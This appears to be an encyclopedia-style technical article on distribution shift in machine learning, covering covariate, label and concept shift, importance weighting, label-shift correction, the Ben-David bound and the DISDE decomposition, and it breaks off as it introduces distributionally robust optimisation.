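# Distribution shift and distributionally robust learning

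## Training data, deployment data and the kinds of shift between them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later applied to. Accuracy usually falls when the two differ. The standard check does not detect this drop because it scores the model on examples held out from the same data set as the training examples. The shift can arise in quite different ways, as three cases show.

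A mobile base station with many antennas uses a rule called a precoder to combine them so that each phone receives its own signal and little of its neighbours'. Numerical algorithms find good precoders slowly, so engineers train neural networks to find them much faster. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Training*, trained such networks on 100,000 simulated channels of a single type, Rayleigh fading, in which the signal reaches each user by many scattered paths. They then tested the networks, without retraining, on channels where the users' signals resembled one another, as happens when users crowd together. One network with ordinary training reached 100.3% of the numerical algorithm's data rate when the correlation between users was 0.2, but 72.6% when it was 0.8.

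Mismar, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention*, built a model to predict churn (which customers will leave) at a telephone operator with tens of millions of prepaid customers. They scored it by $F_1$, which combines precision (how many of the flagged customers leave) with recall (how many of the leavers the model flags). On unseen customers from the training period, $F_1$ was 0.82. In the next two monthly windows it fell to 0.75 and then 0.57. The paper lists price changes, new tariffs and rivals' campaigns among the things that alter customers' behaviour, but does not trace the fall to any one of them.

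In the last case, only the definition of the label changes. Banks commonly count a borrower as in default after three months of missed repayments, but Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that four months might serve better if economic conditions changed. If a bank made the switch, some of its customers would be labelled differently even though their records were the same. A classifier fitted to the old definition would still predict default as previously defined.

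### Risk and the ordinary guarantee

The input, such as a customer's record or a radio channel, is $X$, and the label to predict is $Y$. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of the two. The training data come from the source distribution, $P$, and the data the model receives in deployment come from the target distribution, $Q$. An environment, or domain, is a setting, such as a hospital, a state or a radio site, whose data share one distribution.

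A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the truth is $y$; the simplest gives 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a model is its expected loss:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Since nobody knows $P$ exactly, training replaces the expectation with an average over the $n$ examples at hand and picks the model that makes this average smallest:

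$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where $\mathcal H$ is the set of models under consideration. The precoder also fits this scheme, but it needs no labels because a formula gives the data rate for any channel and precoder, and the loss is the negative of that rate.

Why trust the average? Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the standard answer for a finite $\mathcal H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on the training sample by no more than

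$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\Big(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

With a million candidate models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 3 percentage points. With a million examples it is 0.3 points. The formula does not include $Q$, because the bound rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation, and the expectation here is the risk on the source. More source data therefore gives a better estimate of $R_P$, but $R_P$ may be the wrong quantity to estimate. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, describe ERM as offering no protection against a mismatch between source and target. Hand suspected that the assumption of a common distribution fails more often than it holds.

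The quantity of interest is $R_Q$, and on paper the source data can supply it, provided that everything possible under $Q$ is also possible under $P$:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\,\frac{Q(X,Y)}{P(X,Y)}\right].$$

Estimating the full density ratio between the target and source distributions requires labelled data from both, and anyone with plenty of labelled target data could train on that instead. In the classical kinds of shift, the two distributions share a factor that cancels, so only the rest of the ratio has to be estimated.

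### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Covariate shift means that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, so the ratio reduces to $Q(X)/P(X)$. Biased sampling is a common cause. Kouw and Loog imagine a survey on whether a city is overpopulated, carried out on the main square, where people from the crowded centre are over-represented. The precoder is another example, because some channels appear more often than they did in training, but the best precoder for any given channel stays the same.

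Label shift means that $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, so the density ratio $Q(X,Y)/P(X,Y)$ reduces to $Q(Y)/P(Y)$. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer without changing the clinical picture in people who catch it.

With concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Redefining default causes this directly, as does a small change of wording in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), where three language models sorted texts according to written definitions. When a definition of terrorism was changed to count an assassination only if the target dies, all three models switched their label for the same text from "include" to "exclude".

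The table below shows an invented churn example. Each customer has either low or high phone use, and either leaves or stays.

| Quantity | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(X)$: low users among all customers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| $P(Y \mid X)$: leavers among low users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $P(Y \mid X)$: leavers among high users | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
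| $P(Y)$: leavers among all customers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| $P(X \mid Y)$: low users among leavers | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| $P(X \mid Y)$: low users among stayers | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Several quantities change in every column. Under covariate shift, the overall rate of leaving rises from 0.40 to 0.52, although low users and high users each leave at their old rates, so a change in $P(Y)$ does not prove label shift. Under label shift, the chance that a low user leaves drops from 0.60 to 0.20. Flagging every low user remains the best available rule only under covariate shift, which is one reason the kinds of shift affect accuracy differently.

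Definitions of the last column vary. Kouw and Loog use "concept shift" only when $P(X)$ stays constant. The wider usage, also called a $Y|X$ shift, covers any change in $P(Y\mid X)$, whether or not $P(X)$ changes, and it suits real data better. Under that usage, label shift is also a $Y|X$ shift, but an unusually tractable one, because knowing the new class proportions is enough to correct it.

Both usages have a problem when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. If a tariff did not exist during training, the source has no $P(Y\mid X)$ for its subscribers, so there is nothing to compare with the target's. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition fails here and propose a replacement based on optimal transport, which matches points of one distribution with points of another.

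### Real shifts mix the kinds

Shifts in practice are seldom of only one kind. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) treats change over time as a combination of covariate, label and concept shift. The online game Blade & Soul switched from a subscription to free play in December 2016, and *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (2018) drew its two test sets from before and after the change. Free entry could plausibly alter who plays, how many of them quit and how likely a player is to quit after a week's absence.

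Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tried to measure how much accuracy models lose to changes in $P(X)$ and how much to changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. They trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and applied them to another. In the July 2023 version, an income classifier lost 10.3 percentage points between California and Puerto Rico, 89% of it due to changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. A classifier for public health insurance lost 16.5 points between Nebraska and Louisiana, 62% of it due to changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. For the same task between 2010 and 2017, the loss was 6.4 points, and only 13% of it was due to changes in $P(Y\mid X)$.

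They attribute the large $Y|X$ shares to missing variables. Two people with identical census records can live in very different economies, which the table doesn't record. When they added the person's command of English to the Californian model's inputs, its loss in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. So whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on which variables the data set records. With images, the pixels hold most of what determines the label, because annotators usually work from the picture itself. This may be why research driven by vision and language has concentrated on changes in $P(X)$, a focus noted in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024).

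It is hard to tell from outside which kind of shift has occurred. In the telephone operator's case, recall barely moved between the two later windows (0.76 and 0.75), so the $F_1$ scores imply that precision fell from about 0.74 to about 0.46. A drop in the share of leavers would lower precision, but for label shift alone to explain the fall, the odds of leaving would have had to fall more than threefold in a month. Only about 0.25% of the input features crossed the operator's drift threshold in either window, and Mismar and colleagues conclude that their indicators do not explain the drop in performance. A change in $P(Y\mid X)$ seems more likely, but that is still a guess, because indicators that check one feature at a time can miss changes in how features combine.

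*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that corrections designed for one kind of shift fail when several kinds occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies one compromise, which is to assume that the ratio $Q(X,Y)/P(X,Y)$ is a function of $X$ times a function of $Y$. This assumption, called factorizable joint shift, covers covariate shift and label shift together, but not an arbitrary change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

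### What the learner has seen of the target

Li and colleagues note that reliable learning from a source sample alone is in general impossible if the shift is unlimited. Every method therefore needs either more data or an assumption.

Sometimes labelled data is available from several training environments but not from the target. Learning in this setting is called domain generalisation. For example, a developer might have records from five hospitals and want a model for a sixth. The hope is that differences among the known hospitals indicate how the unknown one will differ, but how much they indicate depends on the target. If the sixth hospital is a mixture of the other five in unknown proportions, the task is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes. The precoder problem was harder, with only one training environment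 and an unseen target.

Domain adaptation is training with some data from the target, which is often unlabelled. For example, a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner soon has plenty of images from it, but annotations by radiologists remain expensive. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate $Q(X)/P(X)$, and so to correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the target. They are not enough to detect a pure concept shift. In the table, low users make up half of all customers in both the source and the concept-shift column, so an analyst who saw only the inputs would find no difference.

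A few labelled target examples help because they provide direct evidence about $P(Y\mid X)$. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the target helps considerably. But such labels may arrive late. In online retail, according to *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024), a month or a year can pass before a company knows that a customer has left. Hand gives an example from a British bank's two-year personal loans. By the time the bank knew how its first 5,000 loans had turned out, it was dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer, and a decision tree fitted to the early customers was losing its advantage over a much simpler linear rule.

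### Two families of remedy and their origins

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. The set's radius must be large enough to include the target distribution, but increasing it makes the model more conservative, because the model is then optimised against shifts that may never occur.

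Causally invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, assuming that such a relation is causal and will hold in new environments. It discards spurious features, which predict the label in training but may not do so elsewhere.

Econometricians and medical statisticians studied sample-selection bias intensively while, by Hand's account, classification researchers paid it little attention. Lenders had their own name, reject inference, for the problem that a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed correcting covariate shift by weighting the training examples, and machine-learning researchers then looked for better ways to estimate the weights. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) developed largely within operations research. Li and colleagues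 trace its ambiguity sets from conditions on means and variances, around 2010, to statistical distances, especially the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Most of that theory lets the radius of these sets shrink to zero as data accumulate, which guards against overfitting but does little about a lasting change of environment. Work on the causal approach began to take shape in 2012, when Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues connected the kinds of shift with the direction of causation. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), covariate shift goes with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. Methods that search several environments for a stable relation followed later that decade.

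## How a mismatch becomes a loss of accuracy

Accuracy can fall even when a model is still the best one available. In the invented churn example, covariate shift raises the share of low users from 50% to 80%. Low users are harder to predict than high users, so a rule that flags every low user as a leaver is now wrong for 36% of customers instead of 30%. Retraining would not help, because the rule is still the best one available. Other losses are avoidable in principle. They arise mainly when the model is too simple to fit all the inputs equally well, its decision threshold assumes the old class proportions, an unrecorded variable has changed, or the model relies on a feature whose link with the label held only in the source data.

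### A model too simple for the whole input range

Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, $x$ takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, and the model is a straight line. The probabilities of these values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in the source, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in the target. No straight line passes through all three points, and least squares leaves the largest error where data are scarce. The line fitted to the source misses by 0.95 at $x=2$ and by 0.21 at $x=0$. Its mean squared error is 0.19 on the source but 0.49 on the target, where $x=2$ is common. A different line would have an error of only 0.19 on the target.

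Importance weighting finds that better line without any target labels. Write $p$ and $q$ for the source and target probabilities. Under covariate shift the density ratio reduces to $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, so the target risk is a weighted source risk:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Training then minimises the weighted average $\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. In the example the weights are 0.22, 1 and 4.5, and with enough data the weighted fit is the best line for the target.

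The weights are usually unknown. One way to estimate them is to pool equal numbers of unlabelled source and target inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input $x$ probability $\pi(x)$ of coming from the target, the estimated weight is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$.

Weighting matters only if the model is too simple. A quadratic curve passes through all three points whatever their weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this classical observation to kernel ridge regression, which ranges from linear models to very flexible ones. As data accumulate, the unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the source, and the weighted fit approaches the best approximation for the target. These two approximations are the same when the model class contains the true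 function.

Large neural networks come close to that case, which may explain a 2019 experiment described by Gogolashvili and colleagues. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that importance weights affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. By then, the weights were multiplying losses already close to zero.

### What weighting costs

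The weighted average is right in expectation but can vary a great deal from sample to sample. In the example, the points at $x=2$ make up a tenth of the source data and carry 45% of the total weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out the cost for losses between 0 and 1. If $M$ is the largest weight and $\mathcal H$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

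$$R_Q(f)\le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\frac{2M\big(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac1\delta\big)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\big(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac1\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

The weights average 1, so their variance is $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1$. With a million candidate models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 6 percentage points if all weights equal 1, and about 10 with the example's weights, for which $M=4.5$ and $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=2.5$.

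A very large maximum weight is not always a problem. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) compares two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose means differ by 0.05. Their ratio grows without limit far from the centre, but points that far out almost never occur, and $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is only 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible with unbounded weights if this second moment is finite. For bell curves, it is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.

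They also tested two-dimensional data on either side of that limit. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, importance weighting learned quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. The choice of classifier depended on the few source points far from the center, which received enormous weights.

More features make this worse, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns. If each of $d$ independent, normally distributed features shifts by half a standard deviation, then $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=e^{d/4}$, which is 2.7 for four features and about 150 for twenty. This calculation assumes that the weights are known. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the weights are either known or bounded, so it doesn't cover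 the hardest case, in which they are both unbounded and estimated.

Weighting can increase the error when there is little data. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, predicted birth weight from American birth records with a linear model, using 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. Weighted least squares had a larger average error than ordinary least squares at all four sample sizes, from 50 to 200 births. Both did worse than a method that replaces $w$ with $w^\lambda$ for several values of $\lambda$ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), and averages the resulting models. The variance added by weighting would matter less with thousands of records.

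Larger samples do not help where the source has no data at all, as with subscribers to a new phone tariff. If $p(x)=0$ and $q(x)>0$, the ratio is undefined and there is no example to weight. Importance weighting then estimates the risk only on the part of the target that the source covers, and the model extrapolates to the rest.

### A threshold set for the old class proportions

Under label shift, even a model with perfect source probabilities makes avoidable errors, because those probabilities incorporate the old class proportions. Bayes' rule gives $p(x\mid y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$. Label shift leaves $p(x\mid y)$ unchanged, so $q(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,q(y)$. Substituting and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the prior correction:

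$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,q(y')/p(y')}.$$

With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds of class 1 by a constant

$$k=\frac{q(1)/q(0)}{p(1)/p(0)}.$$

Predicting class 1 when its target probability exceeds one half therefore means predicting it when the old probability exceeds $1/(1+k)$.

In the churn example, leavers fall from 40% to 10% of customers, so $k=1/6$ and the threshold on the old probability rises from 0.50 to 0.86. A low user's old probability of leaving was 0.60, which the correction turns into 0.20. The old rule of flagging all low users is now wrong for about 33% of customers. Flagging nobody is wrong for 10%. (A company that loses more from a missed leaver than from a needless discount would use another threshold, but the correction would shift that one too.)

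The correction needs the new class proportions, and unlabelled data can supply them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Since the appearance of a sick patient's X-ray has not changed, the classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate have not changed either, and

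$$q(\text{flagged})=\text{hit rate}\times q(1)+\text{false-alarm rate}\times\big(1-q(1)\big).$$

Suppose the classifier catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients, which is consistent with the original 0.1%. Solving for $q(1)$ gives a prevalence of about 8.3%, well above the 5% that the classifier flags. The threshold on the old probability should then drop from 50% to about 1.1%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, one for each class. The system has a unique solution if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible and every class in the target also occurs in the source.

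This estimate of the proportions works even if the classifier's probabilities are poor, because it uses only how often each prediction occurs. The prior correction does need good probabilities, because it multiplies them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibration first, which means adjusting their scores until events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. However, imperfect calibration doesn't necessarily ruin the correction. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested another estimator of the class proportions, which depends on the classifier's probabilities, in simulations that deliberately distorted them. The estimates got worse but were still much closer to the truth than the old proportions.

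Misdiagnosing the shift is more dangerous, because it can move the decision threshold the wrong way. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) analyse a classifier with one input, whose values follow a bell curve centred at $-\mu$ for one class and $+\mu$ for the other. The two classes are equally common in the source, so the best threshold is 0. Suppose the average input rises in deployment. If this is because every input has moved to the right, as after a change of sensor, the threshold should move right with the average, but if it is because the positive class has become more common, the threshold should move left.

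With $\mu=1$, a standard deviation of 1 and a new average of 0.6, raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the error from 20% to 16% if every input has moved by the same amount. If instead the positive class now makes up 80% of cases, the same adjustment raises the error from 16% to 29%, while the correct threshold of $-0.69$ would have lowered it to 11%. The average alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Jhawar and Wang point out that richer evidence sometimes can, and here the full distribution of inputs would. It stays symmetrical if every input has moved, but becomes lopsided if the positive class has become more common.

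### An unrecorded variable that changes

Let $U$ be a variable that affects the label but is missing from the data. The law of total probability gives

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y,u\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X).$$

Even if $P(Y\mid X,U)$ is stable, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes when the mix of people who share the input $X$ changes, because it averages $P(Y\mid X,U)$ over those people.

Say that, for some input $x$, the probability of $Y=1$ is 0.9 when $U=1$ and 0.3 when $U=0$. In the source, $U=1$ for 70% of the cases with this input, and

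$$P(Y=1\mid x)=0.9\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.72.$$

In the target the share is 20%, and

$$Q(Y=1\mid x)=0.9\times0.2+0.3\times0.8=0.42.$$

The right answer changes from 1 to 0. A model that learned the source perfectly would still predict 1 and be right in 42% of these cases, down from 72%. More source data would only confirm the figure of 0.72. Importance weighting doesn't help either, because the input is the same, and the prior correction assumes that $P(X\mid Y)$ is stable, which may not hold after this change.

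Recording $U$ would turn the problem into covariate shift on the pair $(X,U)$. The best rule in both the source and the target would be to predict 1 when $U=1$ and 0 when $U=0$. It would be right in 84% of source cases and 74% of target cases. Accuracy would still fall because cases with $U=0$ are less predictable, but no rule using the same information could do better.

By Bayes' rule, $P(u\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid u)\,P(u)$, so a change in how common $U=1$ is in the whole population is enough to change it. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the kind of shift this produces depends on what $U$ affects. If $U$ affects only the label, and the label produces the inputs, a change in $P(U)$ appears as label shift. If $U$ affects only the inputs, and the inputs determine the label, it appears as covariate shift. If $U$ is a hidden confounder,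 meaning an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the label, then $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change. $P(X,Y\mid U)$ stays the same, but nobody can check this or use it directly without a record of $U$.

A hidden confounder can also mislead a model during training. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, $Y$ rises with $X$ inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards.

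### A feature whose link with the label breaks

Sometimes a model relies on the wrong feature of the input, even though the input contains everything needed for the right answer. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) trained a small convolutional network to tell whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. They compressed the training pictures with glasses more heavily, which lowered their quality by a barely visible amount, and left the others unchanged. The network's error was 2% on new pictures prepared the same way, but rose to 65%, worse than chance, on a test set in which the pictures without glasses had the lower quality.

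Ordinary training leads to this result because it minimises average loss on the source, and the quality of the picture really does predict glasses there. Imagine two indicators that are independent once the label is known. One, the visible shape of the glasses, is right 80% of the time; the other, picture quality, is right 95% of the time. With equally common classes, the log-odds of glasses are the sum of two contributions:

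$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid \text{shape},\text{quality})}{P(Y=0\mid \text{shape},\text{quality})}=\pm\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}\pm\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx\pm1.39\pm2.94.$$

When quality and shape disagree, quality is more likely to be right, so the best source classifier follows quality alone and is right 95% of the time. If the link reverses, so that quality indicates the right answer only 5% of the time, this classifier's accuracy falls to 5%. A classifier that used only shape would be right 80% of the time in both cases. The real network still got 35% of the reversed pictures right, so it presumably used the glasses themselves to some extent.

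Giving up a spurious feature lowers accuracy on the source data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained another network with a penalty for making different predictions on pictures of the same person wearing glasses, since glasses appear in all of those pictures and can't explain the difference. Its error was 13% on pictures like the training set and 28% on pictures with the spurious correlation reversed. A developer who tested both networks only on held-out source data would have chosen the first, which had a 2% error there.

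They built the link between quality and glasses on purpose, and complete reversals of this kind must be rare in practice. But models also rely on whatever predicts the label in data that wasn't constructed this way. In earlier work they cite, models that recognised a person's gender from images of the iris owed their good results largely to traces of mascara, and accuracy dropped on a data set without cosmetics.

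The glasses experiment does not fit neatly into any one of the three classical kinds of shift. A person can see the glasses at any compression level, so $P(Y\mid X)$ barely changes for the complete picture, and the shift looks like covariate shift. But the relationship between picture quality and the label, $P(Y\mid \text{quality})$, reverses. Importance weighting would not restore the network's accuracy, because the training data contained few or no sharp pictures with glasses.

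### The Ben-David bound

Can a developer bound the loss in advance, without knowing how it will come about? The best-known attempt is a result for two-class problems that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For every classifier $f$ in a class $\mathcal H$,

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

where $R_P(f)$ is the error on the source, and

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(h(X)\ne h'(X))-Q(h(X)\ne h'(X))\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

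The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ depends only on the inputs. It is large if some pair of classifiers in $\mathcal H$ agree on the source and disagree on the target, or the reverse. The best joint error, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can achieve. It is large when the correct labels on the source conflict with those on the target.

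To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Wherever $f$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or $f$ and $h^*$ disagree, so $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(h^*)+Q(f\ne h^*)$. By definition, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P(f\ne h^*)\le R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

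The bound identifies what has to be small for learning to transfer, but its numerical value is often useless. The divergence is determined by the worst pair of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, whether or not their disagreement is relevant to the task. Suppose two hospitals' scanners leave slightly different backgrounds in their images, and a large neural network can tell perfectly which hospital an image came from. Half the divergence is then close to its maximum of 1, and the bound allows any error, even if the background makes no difference to the diagnosis. Restricting $\mathcal H$ to simpler classifiers reduces the divergence but tends to raise the other two terms.

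The best joint error depends on target labels, which the developer usually lacks. It can also make the bound exceed 1 even when the distribution of inputs has not changed. Suppose that every input behaves like $x$ in the hidden-variable example and that $P(X)$ is the same on the source and the target, so the divergence is zero. Predicting 1 everywhere has an error of 0.28 on the source and 0.58 on the target. No classifier has a lower combined error, so $\lambda=0.28+0.58=0.86$. The bound on the target error is then $0.28+0+0.86=1.14$, although the true error is 0.58.

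### Splitting a loss into an X part and a Y|X part

When some labelled target data are available, measuring the loss of accuracy is more informative than bounding it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method that divides this loss according to its cause. The target sample must be large enough to evaluate the model but can be too small to train a new one.

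Let $r_P(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid X=x]$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ in the source, and $r_Q(x)$ the same for the target. To isolate a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, one should compare $r_P$ and $r_Q$ over the same inputs. That is possible only for inputs that occur on both sides, so Cai and colleagues introduce a shared distribution $S$ with density

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

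which is high only where both $p$ and $q$ are high. The change in risk then splits exactly:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{X\text{ shift, source to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{Y\mid X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{X\text{ shift, shared to target}}.$$

The source-to-shared part is large when inputs on which the model had high loss in training have become more common. The shared-to-target part is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. For the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$, the shared distribution gives the values 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The loss rises from 0.19 on the source to 0.30 on the shared distribution and 0.49 on the target. The $Y\mid X$ part is zero, as it should be under covariate shift.

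There is no sample drawn from $S$, but reweighted source and target examples can serve as one. Source examples are weighted in proportion to $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ and target examples in proportion to $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Both ratios can be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Neither ratio can exceed 1 before rescaling, so the method mostly avoids the very large weights that cause problems in ordinary importance weighting. However, $S$ does not exist if source and target have no inputs in common.

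Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had arranged and therefore understood. Three models used American census data to predict whether a person had a job. They also applied the method to a classifier of land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. For the satellite images, $X$ stands for the features the network had learned. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

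| Case | X shift, source to shared | Y given X shift | X shift, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education unrecorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25 only, to the general population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, to the general population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

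The transfer from West Virginia to Maryland involves an unrecorded variable, education. Marylanders tend to have more of it, and it affects employment. Most of the loss falls under $Y\mid X$, as the derivation predicts. Retraining on West Virginian data that included education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any Maryland training data. The decomposition did not identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst would have had to think of it. Liu and colleagues used the same decomposition for their transfers between states.

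The two age cases show when importance weighting is enough. A model trained only on people up to 25 had an accuracy of 66% on the general population, and training on new data from all ages raised it to 73%. When young people were only over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The relative size of the two $X$ parts is only a rough guide to which remedy will work. The shared-to-target part was still larger in the case where reweighting worked, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the parts is somewhat arbitrary.

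DISDE also requires a loss that is an average over individual cases, so it does not apply directly to $F_1$, the measure that fell sharply at the telephone operator. It could decompose that model's error rate instead.

The satellite images illustrate the trade-off in the Ben-David bound. Domain-adversarial training, a method inspired by Ben-David's work, learns features that predict the label in the source but can't be used to tell whether an image comes from the source or the target. This makes the divergence between the source and target features small. As intended, the two $X$ parts together shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the $Y\mid X$ part grew from nothing to 5.3 points, and accuracy on the target was no better than with ordinary training. Images from the two periods now had similar features but different labels, so aligning the features had replaced a shift in $X$ with a shift in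 $Y\mid X$.

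## Robust optimisation by reweighting the training data

Importance weighting requires a sample of target inputs to estimate the weights. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does without one, because it trains for the worst case over an ambiguity set $\mathcal U(P)$ that the developer chooses in advance:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

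If the set contains only $P$, the objective is the ordinary risk. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses from the set the distribution on which that model does worst.

One common kind of ambiguity set contains only reweighted versions of the training distribution. With $w=q/p$ for the density ratio, the inner maximum becomes

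$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(w)]\le\rho.$$

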